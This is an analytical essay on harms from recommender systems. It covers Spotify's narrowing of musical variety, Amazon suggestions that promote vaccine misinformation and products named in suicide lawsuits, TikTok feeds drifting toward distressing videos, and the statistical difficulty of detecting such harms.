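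Schnidman doesn't have access to Spotify's recommender. The model uses a formula that predicts whether a listener will finish a song, and the formula explains less than 1% of the variation in whether they do. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

### Is less variety a harm if listeners are better off?

In Schnidman's model, listeners' welfare is 3.9% higher with targeted recommendations than with random ones, and 14.6% higher than with a system that promotes whatever is already popular. More songs can make a profit when the service can find the right audience for each, and listeners gain from the wider choice.

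The measure behind these figures is the logarithm of a sum over songs:

welfare = ln(e^u₁ + e^u₂ + … + e^uₙ)

Each u is a song's appeal to a listener. Adding any song raises the total, however similar it is to the others. If every song had an appeal of zero, welfare would be ln 1,053 = 6.96 with all the songs and ln 779 = 6.66 without the 274, a fall of 4.3%. The model's estimate of the loss under random recommendations is 3.8%, so the number of songs alone could account for a loss of about that size.

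The formula counts a near-copy of a hit the same as an equally appealing song in a style nobody has tried. A loss of variety therefore affects the calculation only if it changes the number of songs or their average appeal. The result shows that people probably benefit from help in finding music, but not that this benefit outweighs the loss of variety.

A slightly shorter song hardly harms most listeners. Schnidman estimates that a song's length made almost no difference to whether people played it long enough for it to earn royalties. Listeners who like long or unusual music have more to lose, and an average across all listeners may not show their loss.

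Recommendations affect musicians more directly, and can help or harm them. Targeted recommendations help to pay for songs that would otherwise have lost money. Under a system based on popularity, only 291 of the 1,053 songs would have made a profit. But Schnidman warns that musicians whose work departs from what the algorithm favours may become harder to discover and earn less. A composer of nine-minute pieces could lose income this way even if nobody at Spotify meant to disfavour long music.

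Recommendations may also harm music as a whole by keeping some songs from being made, a loss no listener would notice. In *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023) make the general argument that systems which try to recommend the most relevant items can still favour popular, established or similar ones, because they predict tastes from incomplete data and then learn from the results. Over time, this could reduce variety and innovation even on a platform whose interests broadly match those of its users. They reason from first principles and don't estimate how large the loss is.

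On this evidence, the narrowing of music is a mild side effect for the typical listener and possibly a serious one for some musicians. Calling it a harm to culture depends on valuing variety for its own sake or for the sake of future listeners, and play counts can't show whether we should value it in those ways.

### When someone pays for the recommendation

Some steering on Spotify is deliberate. Under Discovery Mode, which Spotify announced in 2020, a label or artist selects songs to promote and accepts a lower royalty on some of their plays. In return, the recommender becomes more likely to choose those songs. Spotify keeps more of the money from each of the lower-royalty plays, so it has a commercial reason, unrelated to the listener's taste, to recommend the songs. Schnidman cites a theoretical model in which a platform directs people to songs with lower royalties even when other songs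 would suit them better.

In this case, Spotify is steering listeners intentionally. Any resulting harm is a side effect if Spotify makes the arrangement clear to listeners, but adversarial if it relies on them mistaking a promoted song for a neutral recommendation. The same distinction applies to the kettle whose seller paid for a higher position.

Some subscribers have accused Spotify of misleading them in this way. In *Spotify Payola Class Action*, Levine (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the company quietly let labels and artists pay to place songs in playlists it marketed as personalised. "Payola" is the old name for secret payments to radio stations for playing records. By July 2026, a federal judge had sent the case to individual arbitration and dismissed the class claims, without ruling on whether Spotify had misled subscribers.

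Discovery Mode can't explain the findings from 2018 and 2019, because Spotify had not yet introduced it. Anyone repeating those studies with current data will have to separate songs the system chose because they resembled a person's past listening from songs it chose partly because a label accepted lower royalties.

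## How can Amazon's product suggestions lead shoppers to harm?

Amazon's suggestions can lead shoppers to dangerous products and to books that give false medical advice. Both can do more damage than narrower listening, which is at most a mild harm to the typical Spotify user. Amazon's product pages show rows of other products under labels such as "Frequently bought together" and "Customers who viewed this item also viewed".

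### Suggestions from purchase records alone

A shop can fill such a row without any information about what its products do. *Recommending Complementary Products in E-Commerce Push Notifications with a Mixture Model Approach* (2017) gives a formula for this. With purchases recorded simply as yes or no, the score for suggesting product B to someone who has bought product A is:

score = (people who bought B after A) / √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

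Suppose 100 people have bought a certain camera. Of these, 40 later bought a case that has 400 buyers in all, and 50 later bought batteries that have 10,000. The case scores 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.20 and the batteries score 50/√(100 × 10,000) = 0.05. The case ranks higher, although more of the camera's buyers bought batteries, because the formula corrects for the batteries' general popularity.

The correction also gives weight to very small numbers of purchases. If an obscure product has 30 buyers, and 12 of them went on to buy another product with 120 buyers, that pair also scores 12/√(30 × 120) = 0.20. A shop may require more evidence than this before it displays a pair, but the calculation does not include the reason for the purchases. If a toxic chemical has few customers and many of them mean to harm themselves, the other things they buy will score highly, and the shop may suggest them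 to the next person who looks at the chemical.

This is a simple case of collaborative filtering, not Amazon's own formula. Engineers know that the method makes mistakes. *Complementary Recommendation in E-commerce* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that people often buy bananas and bottled water together although the two are unrelated. *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (Osowska-Kurczab, Nazarko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online marketplace Allegro that limits suggestions to product categories that logically belong together.

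That should give photographers better suggestions, but it doesn't address safety. Products that people combine to hurt themselves do work together, so they are a good match by the usual standard. Likewise, if readers of one anti-vaccine book tend to buy another, the second is a relevant suggestion, and purchase records don't show whether either book is true.

### The vaccine audit

Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, measured how often Amazon showed products containing vaccine misinformation. For 15 days in May 2020, their software ran 48 searches on ten vaccine topics, using a browser with no history and sorting the results in five ways. It saved the top ten results each time. It also opened the pages of the top three and recorded the first product in each of five rows of suggestions.

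Juneja and paid online workers then labelled every product as promoting health misinformation, debunking it or neither. Products that promoted misinformation included books against vaccination, T-shirts with anti-vaccine slogans, and supplements sold as cures without regulators' approval.

Of the 3,180 different products in the search results, 10.47% promoted misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. Of the 1,853 different products Amazon suggested, 12.95% promoted misinformation and only about 2% debunked it.

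Those percentages count each product once, however often it appeared. Juneja and Mitra also scored every appearance, giving 1 for promoting misinformation, −1 for debunking it and 0 for anything else. The 16,815 suggestions averaged 0.417. Since that average equals the share promoting misinformation minus the share debunking it, at least 41% of the suggestions must have been for misleading products. Amazon was repeatedly suggesting a fairly small set of misleading products.

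The five rows differed in size and content. The last three columns count different products, and the neutral column includes those that were unrelated to health or could not be classified.

| Row on the product page | Suggestions recorded | Promoting | Neutral | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who viewed this item also viewed | 4,485 | 100 | 331 | 18 |
| Customers who bought this item also bought | 3,133 | 66 | 225 | 11 |
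| What other items customers buy after viewing this item | 2,234 | 57 | 230 | 9 |
| Frequently bought together | 388 | 16 | 111 | 1 |
| Sponsored products related to this item | 6,575 | 98 | 953 | 7 |

In every row of suggestions, pages for misleading products showed more misleading suggestions than other product pages. Past customers' behaviour can't explain all of this, because sellers pay for places in the sponsored row. But misleading products made up about 9% of the distinct products in that row, compared with 22% in the row based on what other customers had viewed.

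Advertising may now play a larger role in Amazon's product suggestions. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) reports that Amazon appears to have given sponsored products more room among its related items. In the paper's sample of battery listings, Amazon's own-brand products received an average of 520 sponsored and 46 unpaid recommendations each. An auditor who doesn't separate the two kinds could attribute a recommendation to shoppers' habits when a seller paid for it.

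The choice of searches also affects the totals. Some searches, such as "anti vaccine books", were for exactly this material, so the percentages don't describe an average shopper's experience. But neutral searches could also produce bad results. The search "vaccine" scored 0.99 in at least one of the five sorting orders, on a scale from −1 to 1 that gives extra weight to the top results.

### What changed after an account showed interest

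In August 2020, Juneja and Mitra ran a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers operate artificial accounts and record what the system shows them. They used software to control 40 Amazon accounts for a week. Each account interacted with a new book every day. Some accounts were given only books that promoted misinformation, some only books that debunked it and some only neutral books. The researchers used adding a book to the cart as a substitute for buying it, because they thought it unethical to buy products and return them.

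Clicking on a book changed an account's homepage, but searching for the book or following its author did not. For accounts that clicked on misleading books, the homepage suggestions became steadily worse, and by the fourth day every suggestion the researchers examined was misleading. Accounts that clicked on neutral books got no misleading suggestions. Those that clicked on debunking books got slightly more misleading than debunking suggestions for three days, then more debunking than misleading ones.

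Accounts that added misleading books to the cart got fewer misleading homepage suggestions than accounts that only clicked on them. Juneja and Mitra took this to mean that Amazon promotes products more heavily when a shopper is interested but hasn't shown an intention to buy. The page layout might also explain the difference, because adding something to the cart brings up an extra row, "Inspired by your shopping trends", and different products there would lower the average.

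Only two accounts tested each combination of action and type of book, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the direction was the same for all three actions that involved a click. The audit shows that the suggestions could show an interested shopper a lot of false health advice, which is a reason to expect some harm. It can't show whether anyone believed the books or refused a vaccine, because the accounts were run by software.

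### Later audits

Misleading health books were still prominent in Amazon's search results in August 2023. For *Selling Misleading "Cancer Cure" Books on Amazon*, Zenone, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2024) collected the first 1,000 English-language books that Amazon returned that month for "cancer cure". Judging by titles and descriptions, they classed 49.4% as misleading, including 23 of the 33 on the first page. One book credited carrot juice with curing advanced colon cancer. Searching for "cancer cure" probably makes misleading books more likely to appear. The study also examined search results, not recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions on product pages had improved since 2020.

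*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) looked for a different harm, manipulation, in Amazon's book recommendations and found no conclusive evidence of it. It used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. The measure works only for people who rate several books in the same category within a set period, so it misses occasional customers and everyone who never posts a rating.

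### Scott v. Amazon

The most serious allegations about Amazon's suggestions concern a toxic chemical and related products. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide between April 2020 and May 2021 after buying the chemical on Amazon. Their families sued in 2022 and 2023.

*Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Whitener, 2026), the Washington Supreme Court's main opinion, sets out the claims against Amazon. The families say that Amazon sold the chemical, which had no legitimate household use, to anyone without checking ages. They say the warnings were inadequate, and that Amazon deleted reviews in which grieving relatives explained how people were using the product. They also say that Amazon's software used two of the labels that Juneja and Mitra audited to recommend related products that would assist a suicide, and that Amazon sent reminder emails advertising these products to people who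 had looked at the chemical.

Two of the four had also bought a related product from Amazon. This doesn't show that a suggestion prompted either purchase, because Amazon's suggestions repeat combinations that earlier customers chose without help. A trial would have to examine what these two people saw and what they would have done without the suggestions.

Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the cases before any trial. It mainly argued that suicide is a superseding cause, a later event that relieves earlier parties of responsibility, and relied on a 1930 Washington decision. It also argued that a seller has no duty to guard against an obvious danger or against misuse of a product that isn't defective. It said no principle could determine how many cases of misuse should make a shop stop selling a product. The trial court let the cases proceed, but an appeals court sided with Amazon in 2024.

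On 19 February 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that suicide does not automatically bar a claim of negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, under the state's product liability law. It also held that Amazon had a duty of reasonable care as a seller, and that a jury should decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of selling the chemical. At this stage a court must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling lets the cases proceed without finding Amazon liable. Amazon can still raise its defences at trial.

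The court based its holding on the sale of the chemical, and the suggestions are one of several allegations. Justice Steven González agreed with much of Whitener's opinion but gave the suggestions more weight in a separate opinion, writing that "Algorithms are not neutral" and that Amazon had created its algorithms to sell more products. González saw no difference between marketing these products together online and putting them side by side on a shop's shelf. If the families prove what they allege, González added, a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or even intentional, not merely negligent.

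The comparison with a shelf is persuasive about the effect on customers, who see the same products together either way. It is less persuasive about how the products came to be grouped, because a shop assistant can see what they are putting on a shelf, while Amazon's software can display this combination before anyone at the company has looked at it. How much that excuses the company depends on what its staff knew and when.

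### How an unforeseen effect becomes a known one

Foreseeability is the legal question of whether a reasonable company should have anticipated a kind of harm. The families say that parents began telling Amazon's customer service in 2018 about suicides involving the chemical, and that eBay and Etsy removed it in 2019 and 2020.

They allege that on 17 March 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration told Amazon and one supplier in a letter that customers had used the product for suicide. The supplier withdrew it immediately. Amazon kept selling other brands, and the youngest of the four people bought one that May, after the other three had died.

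If these claims are true, the harm moved from "worse than expected" to "willful indifference" in Critch and Russell's classification no later than the date of the letter, and perhaps as early as 2018. It would still be a side effect, since Amazon's aim was to make sales. As the families describe it, the letter warned about the chemical, not the suggestions. But a company that learns how people are using a product can easily check what the product's page recommends alongside it.

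Amazon argued that it did not know these customers were likely to use the chemical in this way. In *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026), the privacy group EPIC explains that it told the court Amazon's extensive customer data contradicted this claim. Amazon could have held records that would reveal a pattern without noticing it, so EPIC's argument bears more on what Amazon could have discovered than on what it knew. The alleged complaints and the letter are stronger evidence of knowledge because they informed the company directly.

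Amazon also received notice about health books in 2021. That September, Michigan Public's *An Anti-Vaccine Book Tops Amazon's COVID Search Results. Lawmakers Call Foul* (2021) reported that Democrats in Congress were pressing the company over how its algorithms promoted false COVID-19 cures and anti-vaccine claims. Zenone and colleagues collected the cancer books for their study almost two years later.

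Business groups think the ruling places too much responsibility on sellers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the court to reject liability when customers deliberately misuse a product against the manufacturer's warning. Lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, which criticised the decision, see no way to have prevented these deaths except by banning sales of a chemical that has legitimate uses.

In 2022 Amazon limited sales of the chemical to business customers rather than banning it, and it has since tightened the rules further, according to Halverson (2026), in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*. Removing the related products from the chemical's page would have been a smaller step still, and would have still let laboratories order it. It is less clear whether either step would have saved these four people. Amazon told Halverson that it disagreed with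 the ruling, that customer safety was a top priority, and that people can misuse this product as they can many others. Families have filed at least ten such lawsuits against the company since 2022.

### A different result in Alabama

The Alabama Supreme Court reached the opposite result for another seller. Fisher (2026) reported in Legal Newsline on 3 December 2026 that the families of people who killed themselves with the same chemical can't sue an Alabama company that once sold it. Fisher's summary describes a case about selling the chemical and doesn't mention recommendations, so it gives no reason to think the Alabama court considered González's argument about joint marketing.

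Alabama and Washington also started from different law. Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a 1993 case, *Gilmore v. Shell Oil*, which treated suicide as unforeseeable as a matter of law in negligence claims. The Alabama court later declined to apply *Gilmore* to an intentional wrong, an alleged sexual assault. Washington's court has now left the question of whether suicide is foreseeable to juries. A family in Alabama might therefore gain more than a family in Washington from proving that a company put dangerous products together on purpose, but that is very hard to prove when software chose the combination.

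## Does TikTok's feed lead vulnerable users to distressing videos?

TikTok's main feed, the "For You" page, starts playing videos as soon as someone opens the app, even if they have never searched for anything or followed anyone. Amazon's suggestions, by contrast, appear beside a product that a shopper has chosen to open. In tests, TikTok's feed has filled with sad videos within 20 minutes when the viewer kept watching them. The evidence that such videos damage people's health is weaker.

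### Why the feed adapts so quickly

TikTok's recommendation system uses likes, comments and searches, as well as how long a person watches a video, whether they replay it and how fast they swipe it away. The average video lasts about 30 seconds, according to *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a research review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026). Someone who watches each video to the end therefore gives the system about 120 reactions an hour, far more than Spotify gets from an hour of songs, and someone who skips videos gives it even more.

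Data on viewing time is plentiful but ambiguous, because people may keep watching a video because they enjoy it or because it upsets them. A researcher told the British broadcaster LBC that it hardly matters whether viewers approve of a message, since staying on it for long enough brings more of it. In a letter reproduced in Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), TikTok denied inferring sensitive traits from what people watch and observed that people who enjoy baking videos may not be bakers. Similarly, people who watch sad videos may not want more of them.

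Suppose a teenager named Nora has had a bad week at school. Her feed arrives in rounds of 100 videos, and 5 videos in the first round are sad. She watches sad videos for 30 seconds on average and all others for 10. The system fills half of each new round with its ordinary mix, in which 5% of videos are sad. It divides the other half between sad videos and all others according to how long she spent watching each kind in the previous round.

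In the first round, Nora spends 5 × 30 = 150 seconds on sad videos and 95 × 10 = 950 seconds on the rest, so sad videos take up 13.6% of her time. Their share of the second round is therefore (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 13.6%) = 9.3%.

| Round | Sad videos per 100 | Share of viewing time spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 | 24% |
| 3 | 14 | 33% |
| 4 | 19 | 42% |
| 5 | 23 | 48% |
| Eventually | 31 | 58% |

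Nora has not searched for, liked or followed anything. She used to spend 18 minutes on a hundred videos and now spends 27, which looks like a success. The feed would have changed in the same way if she had found the sad videos comforting.

If Nora then cheers up and watches every video for 10 seconds, the next round will still contain 18 sad videos, and the one after that 12. A 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder told Amnesty International about a similar lag, saying that the feed kept showing him sad videos on days when he felt happy.

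Whether TikTok harms vulnerable people through distressing videos depends on three claims: that the feed shows them more of these videos, that watching the videos worsens their health, and that the feed, rather than their own searching, is the cause.

### Amnesty's test accounts

Amnesty, a human-rights organisation, and two technical partners set up 40 automated accounts, all registered to 13-year-olds, the youngest age TikTok allows. Half simulated users in the United States and half in Kenya, although TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the experiment ended.

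The accounts ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. They never searched, liked, commented or followed anyone. They showed interest only by watching a video twice if its description contained a term from a prepared list. The first group used 150 terms connected with mental health, the second used 480 terms on general subjects such as pets and travel, and the third used both lists. The fourth started with the 150 mental health terms and switched halfway through to 64 terms that Amnesty associated with darker videos.

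Among the American accounts that responded only to mental-health terms, the share of videos with those terms first peaked at 40–55% of the feed, between the fifth and eighth days. In the groups that responded to general subjects, whether or not they also responded to mental-health terms, the share stayed below 10%. Some accounts reached their first peak after 500 or 600 videos, in the second or third hour, while others took 1,500 to 2,000 videos.

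The drift seems to need a narrow and steady signal. Accounts that responded to both lists saw almost no drift, with mental-health videos making up less than 1% of the American feeds. When the American accounts in the last group switched to the darker terms, they found few videos to rewatch, and the share of mental-health videos fell. A teenager who lingers on sad videos but also on football and cooking might therefore see much less drift than Amnesty's headline figures suggest. The test doesn't show how strong those other interests would have to be to limit the drift, because the general list was more than three times as long as the other list.

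Reviewers also watched 540 of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health. They judged 17% of those shown on the first day potentially harmful, and 44% of those shown on the tenth. This category was broad. Of its 147 videos, 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 15 glamorised or trivialised such problems, and 5 encouraged or explained self-harm or suicide, or mentioned plans for it. Amnesty argues, plausibly, that even the milder videos may do damage when they fill a feed, but these counts don't test that claim.

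The feed adapted much faster when a person watched the videos. A researcher used one new account for each of three countries for an hour, and watched videos about sadness or mental health two or three times. On the American account, 57% of videos were about mental-health problems from the 20th video onwards, less than three minutes in. The share was 58% from the 12th minute in the Philippines and 72% from the 20th minute in Kenya.

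People can recognise a sad video from its music, images or on-screen text, but the automated accounts could check only the description. Of the reviewed videos with none of the listed terms, 18% were potentially harmful, so the automated accounts missed many chances to respond and probably understate what a very absorbed viewer would see. The manual accounts probably overstate what most teenagers see, because few people rewatch every sad video and skip nearly everything else.

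### The follow-up in France

Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the manual test with three French accounts in July and August 2025. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost all the videos in all three feeds were related to mental health. Within three hours of viewing, all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

The follow-up also tested how strongly the feed responds to a known viewing history. Researchers copied parts of one manual account's viewing onto new automated accounts, using two accounts for each history. After waiting half an hour, they collected 201 recommendations per account without reacting to any of them. When rewatched sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad, and when they made up 7.6%, 16% were. The feed responded less strongly to videos about self-harm.

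With 402 recommendations per history, chance alone would typically shift these figures by less than two percentage points, so the increase is probably real. But the system may have been following viewing time rather than favouring sadness. The original account had watched sad videos about twice each and skipped most others, so sad videos probably took up a much larger share of its viewing time than of its videos. In Nora's first round, sad videos were 5% of the videos but 14% of the viewing time. A system that followed viewing time would appear to amplify sadness, and would do the same for juggling if someone rewatched juggling videos. The test was also small, with 12 automated accounts, and all the copied histories came from one researcher's viewing.

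Amnesty's American accounts date from 2023, before TikTok's US business changed owners, and the 2025 accounts were French. Neither test can show whether the American feed has changed since.

### TikTok's response

TikTok told Amnesty International in 2023 that its rules ban videos that promote suicide or self-harm or share plans for them. It also said that it breaks up repetitive patterns of videos that "may be fine if seen occasionally", including videos about sadness, hopelessness and dieting. Users could filter out keywords or reset their feeds. Under-18s had a daily limit of one hour, which they could extend by entering a passcode. TikTok defended the passcode by saying that stricter limits might lead more teenagers to lie about their age.

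Amnesty International found no evidence in either investigation that TikTok was breaking up the clusters effectively. TikTok did not comment on the French follow-up's findings before publication. A French mother told Amnesty that she had spent six months reporting harmful videos to TikTok, and that in 90% of cases it replied that they broke no rules. Removing individual videos does little to reduce harm that comes from seeing many permitted videos in a row.

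TikTok has known about the general problem since at least December 2021, when it announced that it was working to avoid overly narrow feeds. Amnesty accepts that the system "was not built to produce" a stream of depressing videos, and attributes the result to the pursuit of engagement. By this account, any harm is a side effect that TikTok could foresee and has tried to reduce, with little success in these tests.

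### What real users received

Amnesty's accounts show what the feed can do under test conditions. Researchers can study what it shows real users by asking them to download and share their viewing records, a method called data donation. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, used this method to analyse 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without.

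The researchers looked for videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for videos that promoted eating disorders. They estimated how likely each person's feed was to deliver each kind, and how likely the person was to "like" it. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an article about the study, reports that compared with other people's feeds, the feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more appearance videos, 142% more exercise videos and 335% more dieting videos (more than four times as many).

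People with eating disorders were much more likely than others to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to like them. The review by Griffiths and colleagues therefore suggests that the feed responds to passive signals such as viewing time. This is a reasonable inference, but the two groups might also have differed in other deliberate choices, such as what they searched for or whom they followed.

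*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a month of viewing by 42 people with eating disorders, who received an average of 5,871 videos each. Judging by hashtags, an average of 139 were about recovery and 39 promoted eating disorders. Videos promoting eating disorders made up 1.2% of the average person's feed, but reached 20% for one person.

These shares are far below those in Amnesty's tests, partly because the study looked for a narrower kind of video, could miss videos with coded hashtags or none, and excluded videos with both kinds of hashtag. Real people also have other interests, which Amnesty's results suggest can prevent most of the drift toward distressing videos. The 2024 and 2026 studies have the same number of patients and the same proportion with anorexia (76%), so they may describe the same people, and I would not count them as independent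 confirmation of each other.

### Does watching the videos make people ill?

Experiments have shown that some TikTok videos briefly make young women feel worse about their bodies. In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg (2024) studied women aged 18 to 28. According to Theravive, a mental-health website, they recruited 273 TikTok users with no past or current diagnosis of an eating disorder and randomly divided them into two groups. One group watched seven or eight minutes of videos that promoted extreme thinness, dieting and exercise. The other watched videos of nature, cooking and animals.

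In *TikToks—even neutral ones—harm women's body image* (2024), satisfaction with body image fell both in the group shown dieting videos and in the group shown neutral ones, but it fell more in the dieting group. Because the groups were randomised, the videos probably caused the difference between them, but the fall in the neutral group is harder to explain. TikTok videos of any kind might lower satisfaction, or people might rate their bodies lower when asked the same questions twice in a few minutes. A group that watched no videos would have helped to separate these explanations.

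The experiment can't show whether such videos cause or worsen an eating disorder, and longer studies have not settled the question. One, described in the review by Griffiths and colleagues, followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months. It found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image or of body image on TikTok use, but it was too small to detect modest changes within individuals. Another followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, and both the disordered eating and the engagement increased over time. This would happen if the videos made the disorder worse or if a worsening disorder drew people to the videos.

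*Blurring the Boundaries* found no significant link between the severity of people's symptoms and the number of recovery or harmful videos they received. With 42 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41 but a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.10. A strong link is therefore unlikely in this group, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

The evidence on sad and suicidal videos is even weaker, because Amnesty International relies mainly on self-reports. Eight young adults in the Philippines told Amnesty that clusters of upsetting videos had affected their wellbeing. Amnesty acknowledges that it is difficult to attribute anyone's mental health to a single factor.

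Amnesty also cites Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl whose death a coroner linked partly to social media. About 13% of the Instagram posts she saw in her last six months reportedly concerned suicide, depression or self-harm. Amnesty found higher percentages on TikTok but warns that the two sets of categories may not match. Her case is a strong reason to take the danger seriously, but a single death involving another service can't show how often TikTok's feed causes such harm.

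### The feed or the user?

People with an eating disorder may look for harmful videos themselves, and the search may be part of the illness. In *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk*, a survey by the American charity NEDA, people who said social media had triggered eating-disorder thoughts or behaviour were more than four times as likely as other respondents to have joined a private group about dieting or extreme thinness. They were also twice as likely to have trouble avoiding body-focused content. The two groups spent almost the same amount of time online.

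Amnesty's automated accounts never searched for anything, so a feed can drift toward distressing videos without searches. Utrecht University's *TikTok's recommendation algorithm is harmful to people prone to eating disorders* describes a similar test with 12 automated accounts that initially showed an interest in dieting, fitness or slim women. Within half an hour, they were receiving a constant stream of videos related to eating disorders.

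Amnesty's researchers chose what the test accounts would linger on, so the results do not separate the feed's contribution from the user's. The drift towards distressing videos requires both a person who lingers and a system that responds by showing more. Lerman suggests why people might linger on idealised bodies without wanting to see more of them. People tend to watch and imitate those who seem successful, and comparing themselves with such people provokes envy, which Lerman counts among the fast reactions that feeds learn from.

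Dondzilo and others studied real users and found that engaging with appearance videos predicted more recommendations of the same kind, according to a review by Griffiths and colleagues. The evidence supports calling the feed one cause of what people see, but it does not show how many fewer distressing videos vulnerable users would see, or how much healthier they would be, under a different feed. A more direct test would randomly give some vulnerable users a feed that ignores viewing time, then compare what they see and how they fare with those who keep the usual feed.

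### When the videos help

Some people watch videos about mental illness because they find them helpful. For *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young British adults with experience of disordered eating. They note that TikTok can make young people feel less alone with an illness, but may also draw them into a spiral of eating-disorder videos. In a survey by Beat, a British eating-disorder charity, 77% thought online spaces could be positive for people with these illnesses. One person said recovery accounts had been a comfort when nobody around them seemed to understand. Others reported getting harmful suggestions after they had used supportive spaces.

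Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* also reports a mixture of harm and help. One participant described watching someone talk about their weight loss and then being shown another video of the same kind.

The viewing records suggest that helpful and harmful videos tend to reach the same people. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, people who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, and 0.81 after controlling for the total number of videos each person received. This could happen because both kinds hold the attention of people with eating disorders, even if TikTok's system doesn't directly link them.

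A single video can also both support recovery and reinforce the disorder. Griffiths and colleagues examined 250 prominent posts with recovery hashtags and found that 58% contained material that supported recovery, while 50% contained something that could reinforce the disorder, such as a before-and-after weight loss comparison. Filtering out the whole subject would remove videos that some people rely on, but exempting posts with recovery hashtags would let many harmful videos through.

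Viewing time also doesn't show whether a recovery video helped. Someone who watches to the end for encouragement gives the same signal as someone who can't stop comparing their body with the one on screen. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues say that not liking harmful videos is unlikely to change the feed. They suggest pressing "Not Interested", blocking creators or resetting the feed, although researchers have not yet established that any of these works for people with eating disorders.

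## Why are side-effect harms hard to detect and prove?

To show that a feed harmed someone, researchers need to know how that person would have fared with a different recommender or none. They call this the counterfactual. Because they cannot observe it, they estimate it by comparing people who had different feeds but were otherwise alike. With side-effect harm, they may not know which people to compare or what to measure.

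### No culprit and no incident

A feed that makes people lose sleep has no attacker for investigators to trace, unlike a flood of fake reviews, and every video in the feed may be acceptable on its own.

Sometimes a recommendation is harmful only because of who sees it. In *Not Just Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024) give the example of a service that keeps recommending baby products to someone who has lost a pregnancy. No safety reviewer would flag a pram, because the product itself is harmless. They argue that researchers must define a harm before they can measure it, and warn that the data and baselines for measuring it may not exist. A shop would first have to think to look for this harm. To measure how often it happens, the shop would then have to find out which customers had lost a pregnancy, which many of them would not want it to know.

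The people affected often can't identify the cause either, because they see only one version of their feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. When asked, 74.2% of participants, including some whose feeds had not changed, said they had noticed no effect on their experience. Others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Yet people who got more hostile posts reported about 5 points more anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling.

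Slow harm is even harder to notice. Someone whose bedtime slips by five minutes a month goes to bed an hour later after a year, but can't say which evening the problem began.

Comparing a feed's users with other people doesn't show whether the feed caused harm, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Among the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues studied, 63% of those who had chosen the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56% of those on the algorithmic feed. The chronological group was also slightly older and used X more often. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but not for traits that nobody recorded, such as a wish to control what one reads. A harm can also lead to more use of the feed, since people who can't sleep have more time to scroll.

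### How a serious harm can disappear in an average

Random assignment accounts for these earlier differences, but a randomised test can still miss a harm that falls on a few people. Suppose a feed doubles the yearly risk of severe insomnia from 5% to 10%, but only in a vulnerable 1% of users. Everyone else stays at 5%, so the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.05%. On a service with 100 million users, that is 50,000 more people with severe insomnia.

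A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that each group in a test needs:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups, and δ is the difference between their rates. With n people in each group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If the company tests everyone, δ is 0.0005, and each group needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0005², or about 3 million people. If it tests only the vulnerable 1%, the rates are 5% and 10%, so p is 0.075 and δ is 0.05, and each group needs 16 × 0.075 × 0.925 / 0.05², or 444 people.

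It is hard to know which people are vulnerable and should be tested. Doctors, complaints and earlier research may suggest a group. Viewing records may too, but a company that uses them this way is guessing at people's health. Any group chosen in these ways will also include people who are not vulnerable, which dilutes the measured effect.

| Vulnerable share of the people tested | Difference between groups | People needed per group |
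|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 percentage points | 444 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 1,500 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | about 32,000 |
| 1% (testing everyone) | 0.05 points | about 3 million |

A company could instead test many groups and look for an effect in each. If it tests 100 groups in which the feed has no effect, about five will show a "significant" one by chance. The usual safeguard is to require stronger evidence for each group. With a threshold 100 times as strict, the required sample size rises from 444 to about 1,040, which a large service could easily manage. The search still fails if none of the 100 groups closely matches the people who are vulnerable.

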